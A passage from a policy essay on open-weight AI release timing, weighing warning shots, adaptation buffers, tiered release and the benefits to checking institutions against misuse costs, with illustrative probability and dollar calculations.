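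Alexander's own best counterargument is that attacks are rare and AI progresses quickly, so nobody may make an attempt between those two points. The size of this problem is easy to estimate. If attacks occur at random, at an average rate of k a year, and the interval lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is

e^(−kT).

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. If AI progress is three times as fast, the interval shrinks to four months and the chance rises to 85%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common and more deadly. If attempts become three times as common and progress doesn't speed up, the chance of no warning falls to 22%. So the plan works fairly well if AI attracts many clumsy attackers first, but badly if the first attacker is competent.

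Even after a clear warning, a ban would stop only new releases, so the models that caused the alarm would still be available. Alexander also expects the hacking alone to get people's attention, though a government might improve cybersecurity in response and do nothing about biology.

Waiting also risks concentrating power. Leicht points out that when Congress acts late, in reaction to events, it has often given the executive more power, as it did with the Patriot Act. After a disaster, a panicked legislature might ban open models and let the executive decide who may use the closed ones. Checking institutions would then lose the open models they were relying on as a fallback.

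But Alexander also thinks the benefits of open models are large enough to give them a chance. In a world that depends on AI, people who own their models may be freer than people who rent them from a company.

### Preparing while open models lag

Once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, everyone knows roughly what criminals will be able to do later. Toner calls the months before the ability spreads an adaptation buffer, and would use them to prepare. In that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, build better systems for detecting diseases, and help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity.

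*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more generally as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In the break-even calculation, adaptation lowers *a*, the monthly harm from misuse. If adaptation cut that harm from $8 billion to $5 billion, the net cost of releasing six months early would fall from $30 billion to $12 billion.

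Toner opposes indefinite efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading, but the argument for adaptation buffers (time to prepare before a capability spreads) is also an argument against releasing dangerous models early. If open models trail frontier models by six months and a developer publishes four months early, only two months remain to prepare. Toner considers the usual delay valuable and favours limited measures to lengthen it. Better forecasts could also help by letting governments start preparing before a frontier model gains a dangerous ability.

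Preparation doesn't depend on an early disaster, so it can protect people from an attack that comes without warning. Masks, disease monitoring and DNA screening are useful whether or not the attacker used AI. But a country can't develop a universal flu vaccine in six months, and governments are often slow to start. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI that could help novices make known pathogens had already begun. In February 2026, two US senators introduced a biosecurity bill that NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) called the most significant policy development of the period.

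Toner admits that preparation might not be enough if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. Under those conditions, open models would also be furthest behind and checking institutions would have the strongest case for early access, so the benefits of early release and the harm from misuse may increase together.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages rather than keep it secret or publish it immediately. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiered release, in which a model becomes more open only as evidence accumulates that people can manage its risks. They reject waiting for clear evidence of harm, because by then the weights may already be public. They also warn that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, as a court might do with its own documents.

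Z.ai used a short version of this approach for GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks is enough to discover some problems, but it is much shorter than the 54-day head start a mid-sized business would need in the earlier example. NTI describes another intermediate stage for biological design tools, in which companies offer only hosted access.

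Tiered release offers some protection against unexpected harms because the developer can withdraw the model at any stage before publication. But the vetted users in the early stages are unlikely to include terrorists, so months without an incident are weak evidence of what terrorists would do with the weights. Before publishing the weights, the developer would still have to rely on tests and on how well society had prepared.

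The early stages could provide most of the benefit to checking institutions. In the earlier example, publication cuts the plotters' chance of success by 10 percentage points. If reserved access alone would cut it by 7 points, publishing the weights would add only 3 points, worth $15 billion, and would no longer justify a $30 billion misuse cost.

This assumes that reserved access keeps working during the power grab. If there is a 50% chance that the plotters can cut it off, its expected benefit falls to 3.5 points. Publication then adds 6.5 points, worth $32.5 billion, which makes it barely worthwhile again. Protecting reserved access from the plotters would therefore weaken the case for publishing dangerous weights early.
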